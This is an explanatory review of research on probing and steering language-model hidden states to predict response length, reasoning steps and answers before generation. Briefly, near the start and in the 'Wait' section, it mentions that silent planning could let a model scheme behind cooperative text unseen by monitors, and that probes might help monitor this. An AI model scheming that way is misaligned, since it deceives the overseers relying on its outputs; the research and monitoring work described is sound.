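# How language models represent the length, structure and content of a response before writing it

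## What does it mean to say that a model has planned its response?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It responds to a question or instruction one small piece at a time, and at each step it outputs only a set of probabilities for the next piece. This procedure does not require the model to determine the response's length, structure or conclusion in advance. But researchers suspect that models determine some of these early, and they look for evidence in the numbers a model computes just before it starts to write.

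Researchers are interested in planning partly for safety reasons. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, warn that silent planning could let a model scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims behind cooperative text, without alerting outside monitors. Companies that serve models to the public also have a practical interest, because forecasting the length of answers helps them schedule many requests on the same machines. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) build on this line of work in *How Much is Left?*. Many researchers call such early information about a response a plan, but they do not all mean the same thing by the word, and others avoid the word.

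### How a transformer writes

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state.

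Each layer does two things at a position. An attention step brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward step transforms what has gathered there. Neither step overwrites the state; both add to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

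where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. The running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: every layer reads from it and writes back to it, and whatever one layer writes stays until another removes it. They also point out that the original token and the final prediction mostly occupy a small share of the stream's dimensions, which run from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. That leaves a good deal of room for information that has no direct bearing on the next token.

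After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The new token is added to the text, and the computation runs again for the next one.

A response ends when the model emits a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a maximum length set by the operator. No other setting controls the length. If the end token is at position $T$, then $r_t = T - t$ tokens remain to be written after token $t$. In a 240-token letter, counting the end token, the model could have stopped at any of 239 earlier positions but continued.

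The decoding method also affects what can be predicted. Under sampling, the same prompt yields responses of different lengths, so a forecast made from the prompt can at best predict the middle of the range, as Merzouk and colleagues note. *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses greedy decoding instead, which gives each prompt a single response. Anyone with the model and enough time could then compute the response's length, structure and conclusion from the prompt alone. The interesting question is whether the model computes some of these properties early and represents them in a form that is easy to read.

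### The pre-generation state

Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier positions, so the state at the fifth word of a prompt cannot reflect the sixth. Only the last position before the response has access to the entire prompt, which is why *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) calls it the "natural locus" for any computation that depends on the full input. The hidden state at this position is the pre-generation state. In a chat system, the token there is usually a formatting marker that opens the model's turn, so the state depends little on the last word the user typed.

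This position is also a good place to look for a plan because the model has not yet written any text that could reveal the rest of the response. Attention gives every later position access to information stored here, through to the final token. However, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) allow in *Parascopes* that a plan may be spread over many positions, in which case examining only one would miss part of it.

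The pre-generation state consists of one state for each layer. Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers* examines, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each state. That is about 131,000 numbers for one position, so nobody can find a plan by inspecting them directly.

### Probes and their baselines

The usual instrument is a probe, a small predictor that a researcher trains to read one chosen property off hidden states. In its linear form it is

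$$\hat{z} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a constant and $\hat{z}$ is the prediction. The dot means multiplying each number in the state by its weight and adding the results. For a yes-or-no property, another function turns the sum into a probability.

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on many prompts and saves the hidden states from before generation begins, then lets the model finish each response and records the property of interest, for instance by counting tokens. The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ on some of the prompts and scores the probe's predictions on the others. The language model stays frozen. The fitted $w$ also gives the direction in hidden-state space along which the prediction rises fastest.

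Suppose a user types, "Write a three-paragraph letter to my landlord about the broken boiler." The model writes 240 tokens, and the third paragraph demands a repair within fourteen days, though the user never asked for a deadline. A researcher trains a probe on thousands of similar requests to predict from the pre-generation state whether the letter will set a deadline, and the probe is right 85% of the time.

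*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, questions whether such an accuracy figure is high or low. If 80% of the letters set a deadline, a rule that always answers "yes" does nearly as well as the probe. If people who mention boilers tend to get deadlines and people who mention noisy neighbours do not, simply counting particular words in the prompt could do as well without looking inside the model. A probe for the number of paragraphs would be even weaker evidence of planning, since the prompt contains the word "three".

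A probe's score therefore needs a baseline. Merzouk and colleagues compare their length probe with three: a constant guess of the median length, which is the best single guess under absolute error; a predictor that sees only the prompt's length and vocabulary; and probes trained on shuffled labels. The shuffling follows a design by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, which Belinkov describes. A probe trained on random labels can succeed only by memorising, so subtracting its score from the real probe's score gives a measure called selectivity. Below, "decodable" means that a probe predicts a property better than a fair baseline does.

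A probe's success is also harder to interpret when the probe is more expressive. *Excess Separability* (2026) repeats the point from the probing literature that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the input, so it might work out the deadline for itself from raw traces of the prompt. A linear probe can only weigh and add, so when it succeeds, the model must already have put the information in a simple form. Belinkov reports an argument for complex probes instead, that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a state contains. For planning, how easily the information can be read seems more relevant than how much there is, because the model's later layers have to read the state as well. A linear probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success, since it shows only that the property is not linearly readable at that layer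 and position.

### Steering

Steering, unlike probing, changes the model's computation. The researcher adds a multiple of some direction to the hidden state during generation and observes the effect on the text.

$$h' = h + \alpha \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The vector $v$ is the direction, often a probe's weight vector $w$. Dividing $v$ by its length $\lVert v \rVert$ means that the size of $\alpha$ sets how far the state moves, and its sign sets which way. In the letter example, a researcher would push the state against the "deadline" direction and check whether the letter still gives the landlord fourteen days. Ablation and activation patching are related methods: ablation removes a piece of the state, and activation patching swaps in the state from a run on a different prompt.

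Steering with a large enough $\alpha$ ruins the text whatever the direction, and a ruined letter also lacks a deadline, so a random direction of the same size is a sensible comparison. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) labels cases where steering produces nonsense "can't say". Merzouk and colleagues note that even a clean effect from their own method shows only that a direction can control the output, not whether the model uses that direction without steering. Ablating or patching the naturally occurring signal comes closer to answering that question.

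### Three claims in one word

Suppose the deadline probe beats all its baselines, and someone says that the model had planned the deadline before it wrote "Dear". They could mean any of three things.

**The information is decodable.** A probe can predict from the model's state before generation whether a letter will set a deadline. The model may still make no use of this information. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its tokens far ahead, but the model isn't planning, because each step needs only the previous number.

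**The model uses the information.** Changing the signal at the start changes the letter. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) hold that probes should only generate hypotheses about this, which interventions then have to confirm. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) use probing to find where a signal forms and activation patching to test whether it drives the text.

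A model can use an early representation to different degrees. Hanna and Ameisen call it forward planning when the representation causes a particular later word, and backward planning when it also shapes the words that lead up to that word. For example, in "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin might form at "Texas" and cause "Austin" two words later, but the model would have written "is" anyway, so this is only forward planning. In the letter, forward planning would mean that the early signal produces the fourteen days in paragraph three. Backward planning would mean that paragraph one also gives the date the boiler failed, because the fourteen days will run from it. Nainani and colleagues have a similar requirement for planning. Suppressing the early signal must change the next token and at least one token on the way to the target, and must remove the target. If the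 signal matters only at the last moment, they call it improvisation.

**The model computed the information for the sake of later text.** *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why the information is there. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it is likely to help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the current one. Training can encourage this because errors on later tokens also adjust earlier computation. With breadcrumbs, the information that best helps with the current token also happens to help with later ones. For example, to choose between "Dear Ms Okafor" and "Hi Jen", the model has to register that it is writing a formal complaint, and formal complaints tend to contain deadlines. A probe could pick up the deadline from that, and later positions could draw on it heavily, even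 if the model computed nothing at "Dear" specifically to help with the third paragraph.

So a model can make full use of a breadcrumb. It can also prepare information that it never uses, such as the name of the local housing authority for a letter that turns out not to need it. And it may use information that no linear probe can find.

Researchers define planning in different ways. Dong and colleagues conclude that a model exhibits "response planning" if a probe on the prompt's hidden states makes non-trivial predictions about the response, and they leave causal influence to future work. Pochinkov and colleagues turn the same idea into an explicit definition, under which planning at a given scale exists if information about content at that scale can be decoded before the model writes it. They acknowledge that a complex probe may infer plans that don't exist and that a failed probe doesn't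 rule out a plan. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, define planning by its function, as "organizing intermediate computations to support coherent long-range generation", which sounds closer to use or purpose than to decodability. Hanna and Ameisen criticise both Dong's group and Pochinkov's for treating successful decoding as planning, and insist on causal evidence. Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word for their own results because those results don't show that the model uses its estimate of length.

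This disagreement is partly about vocabulary, since Dong and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation. But the wording matters because a plan, in ordinary speech, guides what one does, and a reader who learns that a model "plans its response" will assume the same of the model's plan. It is safer to reserve "response plan" for information that is present early and also shapes what the model writes, and to call anything short of that "decodable".

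The strict definitions also have a weakness, because they were designed around words. It is fairly clear how a sentence could make room for "Austin" or for a rhyme, but much less clear which words in a letter make room for its being 240 tokens long, and length is the property that researchers have probed most directly. A causal test for a property like length has to be looser, such as checking whether changing the early signal changes how the model paces the whole letter.

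## Which features of a whole response can be read before the first word?

In a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, Dong and colleagues used probes to predict six properties of a response, including its length, from a model's hidden states before it had written anything. The probes predicted all six better than chance. In a summary for general readers, the researchers write that chatbots "create secret blueprints before they start writing". But they did not compare the probes with a predictor that uses only the prompt's text, so the results do not show how well the wording alone would predict these properties.

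### The six properties

Two of the properties concern a response's structure, two its content, and two what the researchers call its behaviour. For each property, they wrote a prompt that elicits it and inserted items from public datasets. They trained and tested the probe on one dataset and used another to check whether it still works on prompts from elsewhere.

| Property | What the model has to do | Datasets | What the probe predicts |
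|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | Answer a general question or instruction | UltraChat, AlpacaEval | Number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem in numbered steps | GSM8K, MATH | Number of steps |
| Story character | Continue a story with one sentence that introduces an animal | TinyStories, ROCStories | Which of four animals appears |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain in one short sentence, then choose | CommonsenseQA, Social IQA | Which option the model chooses |
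| Answer confidence | Analyse a difficult question, then choose | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge | Whether the choice is correct |
| Factual consistency | Discuss a statement briefly, then take a stance | CREAK, FEVER | Whether the stance fits the facts |

The labels for "answer confidence" and "factual consistency" both record whether the model's answer was right. Neither measures how sure the model is, although the lay summary describes the result as predicting "how confident the AI feels about its answer". Whether an answer is right also depends on facts outside the response. A probe that predicts an error may be detecting that the question is hard or the subject unfamiliar, which would be useful to know but is little evidence that the model has planned its response.

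The researchers discarded responses that were awkward to label: answers over 1,000 tokens, solutions with more than eight steps, and stories with no animal, several animals, or an animal in the first two words. They also balanced the classes, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time for the animal, 20% for the multiple-choice answer and 50% for the two kinds of correctness.

### Models and probes

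The main experiments used four pairs of models with seven or eight billion parameters: Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen2, and Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3. Each pair has a base model, trained only to continue text, and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. A base model doesn't reliably answer a question on its own, so the researchers put worked examples in its prompts.

Dong and colleagues used a probe that is slightly more powerful than a linear one, with a single hidden layer:

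$$\hat{z} = u \cdot \max(0,\; W h + c) + b$$

Each row of $W$ gives a weighted sum of the hidden state $h$, and $c$ shifts these sums. The maximum turns negative results into zero, and $u$ and $b$ combine the results into a prediction. To predict a class, such as which animal, the probe has one output per class, and a softmax converts the outputs into probabilities. The probe's width is the number of rows in $W$. The researchers tried 11 widths, from 1 to 1,024, at every layer of the model.

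Dong and colleagues trained each probe on 60% of the data and held back 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They report test scores for the best combination of width and layer, but do not say whether they chose it using the validation data, as is normal, or the test data. A model with 32 layers gives 352 combinations, and choosing among them on the test data would favour those that scored well by chance. Unless the test sets were very small, I would expect this to add a few hundredths to a score. That cannot account for a correlation of 0.8, but it could obscure small differences between models.

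The probes' data also include states from partway through responses. To get more examples, the researchers cut responses off several tokens before the key information, such as the animal's name or the end of the text, and paired the state at each cut with a matching label. They do not say whether their main scores include these states. This could matter a lot for length, because a probe can raise its score just by detecting that an answer is nearly finished.

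### Length and reasoning steps

For length and steps, the main measure is the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. It is 1 if the probe puts the responses in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one. The AlpacaEval and MATH columns show how well probes trained on UltraChat and GSM8K did on those datasets.

| Model | Length: UltraChat | Length: AlpacaEval | Steps: GSM8K | Steps: MATH |
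|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2-7B, base | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Llama-2-7B, base | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

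The probes predict the length of fine-tuned models' answers well on familiar kinds of prompt. For Qwen2, the Pearson correlation between predicted and true length is 0.85, so a straight-line fit explains about 72% (0.85 squared) of the variation in length. On AlpacaEval, the correlation falls to 0.57 and the variation explained to about 32%.

Dong and colleagues take this transfer as evidence that the probes find patterns in the task rather than in one dataset. The correlations stay above zero for every model, but the probes mostly transfer the order of the values rather than the values themselves. For the fine-tuned Llama-2, the step probe's Spearman correlation on MATH is 0.47 but its Pearson correlation is only 0.12, so it ranks problems by number of steps with some accuracy but predicts the number itself very poorly.

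The researchers also conclude that fine-tuned models encode structure more strongly than base models, and that fine-tuning is needed to reinforce these signals. Their results support this for length but not for steps. On GSM8K, the base Qwen2 does slightly better on steps than the fine-tuned one, and on MATH every base model does as well as or better than its fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned models' advantage on length may be partly due to base models' answers varying less in length, which tends to lower a correlation. In the plots, the base models' answers spread over roughly 400 to 500 tokens, against 800 to 1,000 for the fine-tuned models.

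The larger gap in this evidence is the lack of a comparison with a predictor that uses only the prompt text. Anyone could guess that an UltraChat prompt asking why oceans are important to the global ecosystem will get a longer answer than a request for a date. A maths problem with five quantities is likely to need more steps than one with two. That clue would carry over from GSM8K to MATH, so transfer between datasets doesn't show that the probe reads anything beyond the prompt. Merzouk and colleagues later made the comparison with a text-only predictor for length.

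### Animals and answers

For the four categorical properties, Dong and colleagues plot F1 scores, which amount to accuracy in their balanced data. They describe the scores as significantly above random on the main datasets and still above the baseline in transfer, but give no figures in the text. These predictions cover a short distance.

The story prompt asks the model to continue "with one sentence that introduces a new animal character". One story opens with a big car named Dependable, and the model continues, "As Dependable was cruising down the highway, a chatty parrot". The word "parrot" comes tenth. The opening sentence may also make the animal partly predictable. In another example, a girl named Mia goes for a walk, and the model has her notice some birds in the park. A predictor given only the fact that the story involved a walk might do better than 25%.

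Multiple-choice answers are harder to guess from the wording. One question says that Sammy wants to go where the people are, and offers a race track, populated areas, a desert, an apartment and a roadblock. Counting words won't reliably pick the right option, so a probe that succeeds here is better evidence that the model has worked something out by the end of the prompt. But the model had to explain its choice in one short sentence. It wrote 14 words, ending with "a populated area", and then gave the letter B. Other researchers have looked for early answers in much longer reasoning.

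The evidence has a different weakness for each property. The length probe predicts hundreds of tokens ahead, but much of its prediction could come from the prompt's wording. The wording supplies less of the prediction for multiple choice, but there the probe only has to predict one sentence ahead.

Dong and colleagues address a related worry, which they call first-token shortcuts. If a model has to answer yes or no in the language of the question, a probe could tell "oui" from "yes" just by detecting that the model is about to write French. They therefore require that the next token not reveal the property, and they ask for an explanation before the answer. This deals with clues in the first token but not with clues in the prompt. In their example, the language of the question would also reveal the language of the answer.

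The precaution also doesn't always work. When a base model had to say which of four amino acids is active at neutral pH, it began, "Histidine is the only amino acid", so the first word already named its choice. The probe has to predict whether that choice is correct, which the word alone doesn't settle. Still, the answer was the next thing the model wrote, so it could have picked it without planning any later text.

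### Layers, widths and model size

The six properties were most readable at different depths. Length and steps were hard to read in the early layers, easiest in the middle and somewhat harder at the end. The animal and the multiple-choice answer were most readable in later layers. Correctness was about equally readable in all but the first few layers.

Dong and colleagues say this gradual build-up suggests learned computation "rather than simple statistical correlations", but I don't think it shows that. The last token of a chat prompt is usually a formatting marker, so the state there starts out with no information about the question. Any feature of the prompt, even one as simple as its topic, would emerge gradually at this position.

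The researchers found that probes stop improving at small widths: about 8 for the two kinds of correctness, 16 for length and steps, and 32 for the animal and the answer. None needed more than 128. This is some evidence that the probes do little computation of their own, since a probe that did a lot would probably benefit from being larger. The evidence is limited because even a probe of width 16 on a state of 4,096 numbers has more than 65,000 weights. The researchers interpret the order of the widths as ranking the patterns by complexity, but it may partly reflect how many classes each probe has to tell apart, which is two for correctness and four or five for content.

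The researchers ran the length and story tasks on ten fine-tuned models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, to study the effect of model size. Probes did better on larger models within each family, but size was a poor guide across families. The pattern within families comes from few data points, since Llama-3 and Qwen2 contributed only two models each. Larger models also tend to have hidden states with more dimensions, which give a probe more inputs. The researchers left out the correctness task because the larger models were right too often to provide balanced data.

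Other studies also find stronger signals in larger models. Hanna and Ameisen, who require causal evidence, report that planning ability increases with size in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters.

### Accuracy during the response

Dong and colleagues also applied their probes for the story character and for correctness on the medical questions at evenly spaced points while the model was writing. They stopped just before the animal's name in the stories and continued to the end of the response on the medical questions. In both cases the probes' accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end.

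They interpret this as three phases. The model begins with an overview of its response, then concentrates on local, token-by-token writing, and finally the accumulated text makes the outcome clearer. The recovery at the end is easy to believe, because by then a medical answer contains the option the model chose, and a story sentence has given context for its animal.

The dip may come from the probes. The researchers reused the probes from the main experiments instead of training a new one for each point. Those probes were trained on states from the start of a response and from points where a response had been cut off several tokens before the key information. If most of the cuts fell close to that information, the probes had few training states from the middle and would do worst there even if the signal were just as strong. Training a separate probe at each point would show whether the dip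 comes from the probes or from a weaker signal in the middle. The story task also leaves little room for a phase of local writing, because the whole stretch before the animal is part of one sentence.

### The model's own estimates

If a model's states carry information about its response, the model might be able to report it. Dong and colleagues asked fine-tuned models to estimate the length of their answer in tokens, and gave base models worked examples with the lengths filled in. They asked for the animal in a similar way. They compared the estimates with responses the models had written in separate runs.

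Base models' estimates were about as good as random guesses or worse, and two of the length correlations were slightly negative, at −0.03 and −0.04. Fine-tuned models did only marginally better, and still far worse than the probes. The researchers conclude that models encode more about their responses than they can explicitly access.

The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on many labelled responses, whereas the fine-tuned models received no feedback on their guesses. Unfamiliarity with tokens as a unit doesn't explain the failure by itself, because a ranking measure doesn't penalise a model that consistently guesses twice the true length. However, a model that guessed "200 tokens" for nearly every response would score close to zero even if its states distinguished short answers from long ones. The result shows that asking a model is a poor way to find out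 how long its answer will be, but it leaves open whether the model could learn to report this.

### Sampling and causation

The labels for each prompt come from a single response, generated by greedy decoding. Dong and colleagues suggest that this approximates the average over sampled responses, since greedy decoding reflects the model's most probable output. That seems doubtful for length, because choosing the most probable token at each step may not produce the most probable response, and the result may be longer or shorter than average. For future work, Dong and colleagues propose averaging each property over, for example, ten sampled responses, or training probes to predict a distribution of outcomes.

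The researchers leave open whether models use the information that can be read from their states. Ma and Rui could read an upcoming rhyme from the states of models in three families, but found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information when it wrote.

Several of the uses that Dong and colleagues propose would work even if the signal a probe reads has no causal effect on the response. A company could schedule requests by predicted length or show users a progress bar, and a system could look up documents when a probe predicts a wrong answer. The researchers also hope to steer responses before the model writes them, and the lay summary describes a "safety brake" that could intervene if a model seems about to produce dangerous instructions. A probe that only predicts could be enough to stop such a response, but editing the signal would change the response's content only if the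 model uses that signal when it writes.

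## How accurately do hidden states predict the length of an answer?

Merzouk and colleagues found that a linear probe on the pre-generation state of Llama-3.1-8B predicts the length of its answers to school maths problems with an average error of 42 tokens. The average error is about 50 tokens for a predictor that uses only the wording of the problem, and 59 for always guessing the same length. Dong and colleagues left out the comparison with the prompt's wording. Merzouk and colleagues also measured how much of the remaining error comes from random sampling.

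### Two probes and a countdown

Merzouk and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B, three instruction-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters. The models sampled their answers, up to a limit of 1,024 tokens. Five of the seven datasets contain ordinary questions: school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH), multiple-choice reasoning questions (MMLU-Pro), trivia (TriviaQA) and problems with long worked solutions (OpenThoughts-1k). The other two are synthetic. In "Count", the model has to count from 0 up to a number *n*, and in "Countdown" from *n* down to 0, where *n* is at most 300.

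The prompt-end probe reads the pre-generation state once and predicts the total length. To get predictions for later positions, the researchers subtract one for each token the model writes, a method they call the exact countdown. The every-token probe reads the hidden state at each position of the answer and predicts how many tokens remain. It isn't given the position, so its estimate can rise as well as fall. Both probes are linear and read all the model's layers at once. The baseline, called the median guess, predicts the dataset's median at every position.

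In an invented example of the scoring, the model answers "How old is the son?" in four tokens and then emits the end token.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens actually remaining | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Median guess | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Countdown | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5.0 |
| Every-token probe | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |

The countdown falls at the right rate, but it starts five tokens too high and nothing corrects the error. The every-token probe is off by 2, 0, 2 and 0 tokens. Its estimate rises from 3 to 4 between the second and third tokens because each estimate comes from a different hidden state and nothing keeps them consistent.

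### Accuracy before the first token

The prompt-end probe beat the median guess in all 20 combinations of model and dataset tested. Each cell below gives the average error in tokens, first for the median guess and then for the probe.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 150 / 30 | 148 / 31 | 263 / 135 |
| Countdown | 150 / 5 | 151 / 8 | 265 / 36 |
| GSM8K | 59 / 42 | 116 / 80 | 85 / 75 |
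| MATH | 166 / 115 | 194 / 132 | 175 / 132 |
| MMLU-Pro | 204 / 117 | 205 / 135 | 196 / 132 |
| OpenThoughts-1k | 212 / 142 | 273 / 199 | 196 / 165 |
| TriviaQA | 58 / 44 | 161 / 111 | not run |

On the ordinary questions, the probe's error is between 57% and 88% of the median guess's, so its predictions are better but still far from exact.

The synthetic results are much better but less informative. The training and evaluation sets each contain one response for every *n* from 0 to 300, so the probe was evaluated on prompts it had already seen. In Countdown, the answer also begins with *n*, so the model needs *n* to write its next token, and a probe can read the length from that. Answers to Count always begin with 0, and there the error for Llama is 30 tokens, compared with 5 for Countdown. A probe can still read some information about *n*, but much less precisely, probably because the next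 token doesn't depend on it.

Merzouk and colleagues excluded every answer that reached the 1,024-token limit, since its true length is unknown. For Llama, this removed under 0.5% of answers on GSM8K, but 14% of the evaluation answers on MMLU-Pro, 16% on MATH and 31% on OpenThoughts-1k. Because the scores leave out the longest answers, they don't show whether a probe could predict that an answer will exceed the limit. They are even weaker evidence about reasoning models, which often write far more than 1,024 tokens.

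### Llama-3.1-8B on school maths

GSM8K is the best dataset to examine closely because the exclusions hardly affect it and the researchers ran extra controls on it. The probe's average error is 42.3 tokens, 16.4 lower than the 58.7 from guessing the median length.

The prompt's text alone partly predicts the length of the answer. A linear predictor fitted to the prompt's length and a vocabulary of 5,000 terms had an error of 50.5 tokens, 8.2 lower than the median guess. The error was 52.4 with prompt length alone and 52.0 with the words alone, so the two mostly carry the same information. These simple features therefore account for about half of the probe's advantage over the median guess.

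The researchers then estimated the error that no predictor could avoid. They had the model answer each of the 1,319 test problems ten more times. On average, an answer's length differed by 34.8 tokens from the median of the other nine. This slightly overstates the unavoidable error, because the median of nine answers only estimates the true median. The average difference from the median of all ten was 30.0 tokens, which understates the error because each answer pulls that median towards itself.

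The predictable part of the error is the distance from the median guess down to this floor. The probe's share of it, using the higher floor, is

$$\frac{58.7 - 42.3}{58.7 - 34.8} = \frac{16.4}{23.9} \approx 69\%$$

With the lower floor, the hidden state accounts for 57% of the predictable variation. The same calculation gives 28% to 34% for the predictor that uses only the wording. So most of the predictable variation can be read from the hidden state, about twice as much as from simple text features.

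This is better evidence than Dong and colleagues had, but word counts can't distinguish a maths problem that needs four steps from one that needs two if both use similar words. A stronger text-only predictor might close some of the gap.

The probe also worked on a larger model, Qwen3-32B. On the same problems, the probe's error at the end of the prompt was 49.5 tokens, compared with 69.9 for guessing the median length, almost the same ratio as for Llama.

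### Estimates during the answer

Once the model starts writing, the every-token probe can use information from the text written so far. The table gives the average error for Llama over all positions in its answers.

| Dataset | Median guess | Countdown | Every-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| Countdown | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
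| MMLU-Pro | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts-1k | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
| TriviaQA | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

The median guess has a larger error on GSM8K here (70.2) than at the end of the prompt (58.7) because it is scored on the remaining length at every position, and long answers contribute more positions.

Across the three models, the every-token probe beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 of 20 cases, tied in two and lost in five. Where the probe wins, the states during the answer hold information about length that the forecast at the end of the prompt lacked. This is expected under sampling, since each random choice can make the answer longer or shorter. The losses are more surprising. On OpenThoughts-1k, for both Llama and Olmo, the countdown, which only subtracts from a single forecast, did slightly better than reading the state at every token.

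As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the GSM8K answers after shuffling the remaining token counts within each answer. Such a probe can at best predict the answer's average remaining count, and its error was 67.6 tokens. The real probe, trained in the same run, had an error of 34.5 tokens, so it tracks where the model is in its answer as well as distinguishing long answers from short ones.

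### The jump at "Wait"

Sometimes a model writes an answer, then "Wait", and starts to correct itself. If the probe tracks how much the model still has to write, its estimate should rise at that moment. In one example, Qwen3-4B had just given an age as its answer, and the probe's estimate had dropped to 7 tokens. The estimate rose to 71 at the paragraph break that followed, then to 277 at "Wait". The model had about 800 tokens left to write, so the estimate moved in the right direction but stayed much too low.

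Merzouk and colleagues chose that example to illustrate the effect, so they also tested every "Wait" in Qwen3-4B's 1,287 evaluation answers on GSM8K, which contained 55 of them in 45 answers. The larger models rarely go back on an answer to problems this easy, and Llama never wrote "Wait". The researchers compared the change in the probe's estimate at each "Wait" with the change at 100 tokens at similar positions in other answers where the probe was about as accurate overall. The estimate rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at "Wait", with an increase in 95% of cases, and fell by an average of 0.7 tokens at the comparison tokens.

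The size of the jump is well established, but it is unclear what causes it. The hidden state at "Wait" encodes the word itself, and in the probe's training data "Wait" tends to come before long stretches of text. The probe could have learned to add about 70 tokens whenever the word appears, even if nothing in the state reflects how long the correction will be. The researchers acknowledge this confound. One test would be whether the jump is larger when the model goes on to write a long correction than when it writes a short one.

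Estimates of the remaining length might be useful for safety. If a model writes "Wait" and its estimate doesn't change, it may not actually be reconsidering. This use depends on ruling out the simple explanation.

### Transfer between datasets

A probe might do well on a dataset only because it has learned how long that dataset's answers usually are. To test this, Merzouk and colleagues trained the every-token probe on one dataset and evaluated it on another. Probes trained on ordinary questions beat the median guess for the new dataset in 29 of 44 cases. Probes trained on the counting tasks did so in 2 of 28, both times when trained on Count and tested on Countdown.

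Probes trained on ordinary questions transferred to counting in 10 of 18 cases, but probes trained on counting transferred to ordinary questions in none of 22. According to the researchers, the length of a counting answer depends on one feature of the prompt, the number *n*, so a probe can succeed by finding any direction that tracks *n*. A probe trained on ordinary questions has to find something that correlates with length across many kinds of prompt, which also applies to counting.

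The successes are modest, however. For Llama, the probe trained on OpenThoughts-1k had an error of 100 tokens on Count, compared with 118 for guessing the median and 35 for a probe trained on Count. The test also used only the every-token probe, which can pick up signs of progress in text the model has already written, so it doesn't show how well a forecast made before the first token transfers to another dataset.

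*LEAP* (Yan, Zhong and Li, 2026) tested a forecast made from the prompt alone. Its predictor, trained for Qwen3-8B on real chatbot conversations, still ranked requests well by answer length when applied unchanged to written instructions and competition maths. On requests in languages other than English, the Spearman correlation fell to 0.50. Updating the predictor with the lengths of completed answers brought the correlation back up to 0.82.

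### Predicting length to schedule requests

Yan and colleagues built their forecast to help servers schedule requests. A server can process only a limited number of requests at once, so one that produces a very long answer delays the shorter ones behind it. With a rough forecast of each answer's length, the server can process the short ones first.

Early systems asked the model to estimate the length of its own answer, or ran a small separate model on the prompt's text. TRAIL, which Rana Shahout and colleagues introduced in 2024, used the hidden states of the model already serving the request. It applied a small neural network to a middle layer to predict which range the answer's length would fall into, and revised the estimate as the model wrote. Later researchers changed which hidden states they used and how they made predictions from them.

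Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the main approaches on the same requests in *OUTLETS*. ShareGPT and LMSYS contain real conversations, and Alpaca contains written instructions. The table gives the average error in tokens for forecasts made before the model writes its first token, with the standard deviation of the answer lengths for scale.

| Model and dataset | Standard deviation of lengths | Draft-model states | Neural probe on hidden states | BERT on the prompt's text | Asking the model |
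|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ShareGPT | 277 | 81 | 85 | 133 | 283 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 207 | 46 | 47 | 103 | 285 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LMSYS | 299 | 71 | 92 | 127 | 179 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, ShareGPT | 537 | 187 | 211 | 262 | 936 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Alpaca | 374 | 172 | 189 | 200 | 656 |
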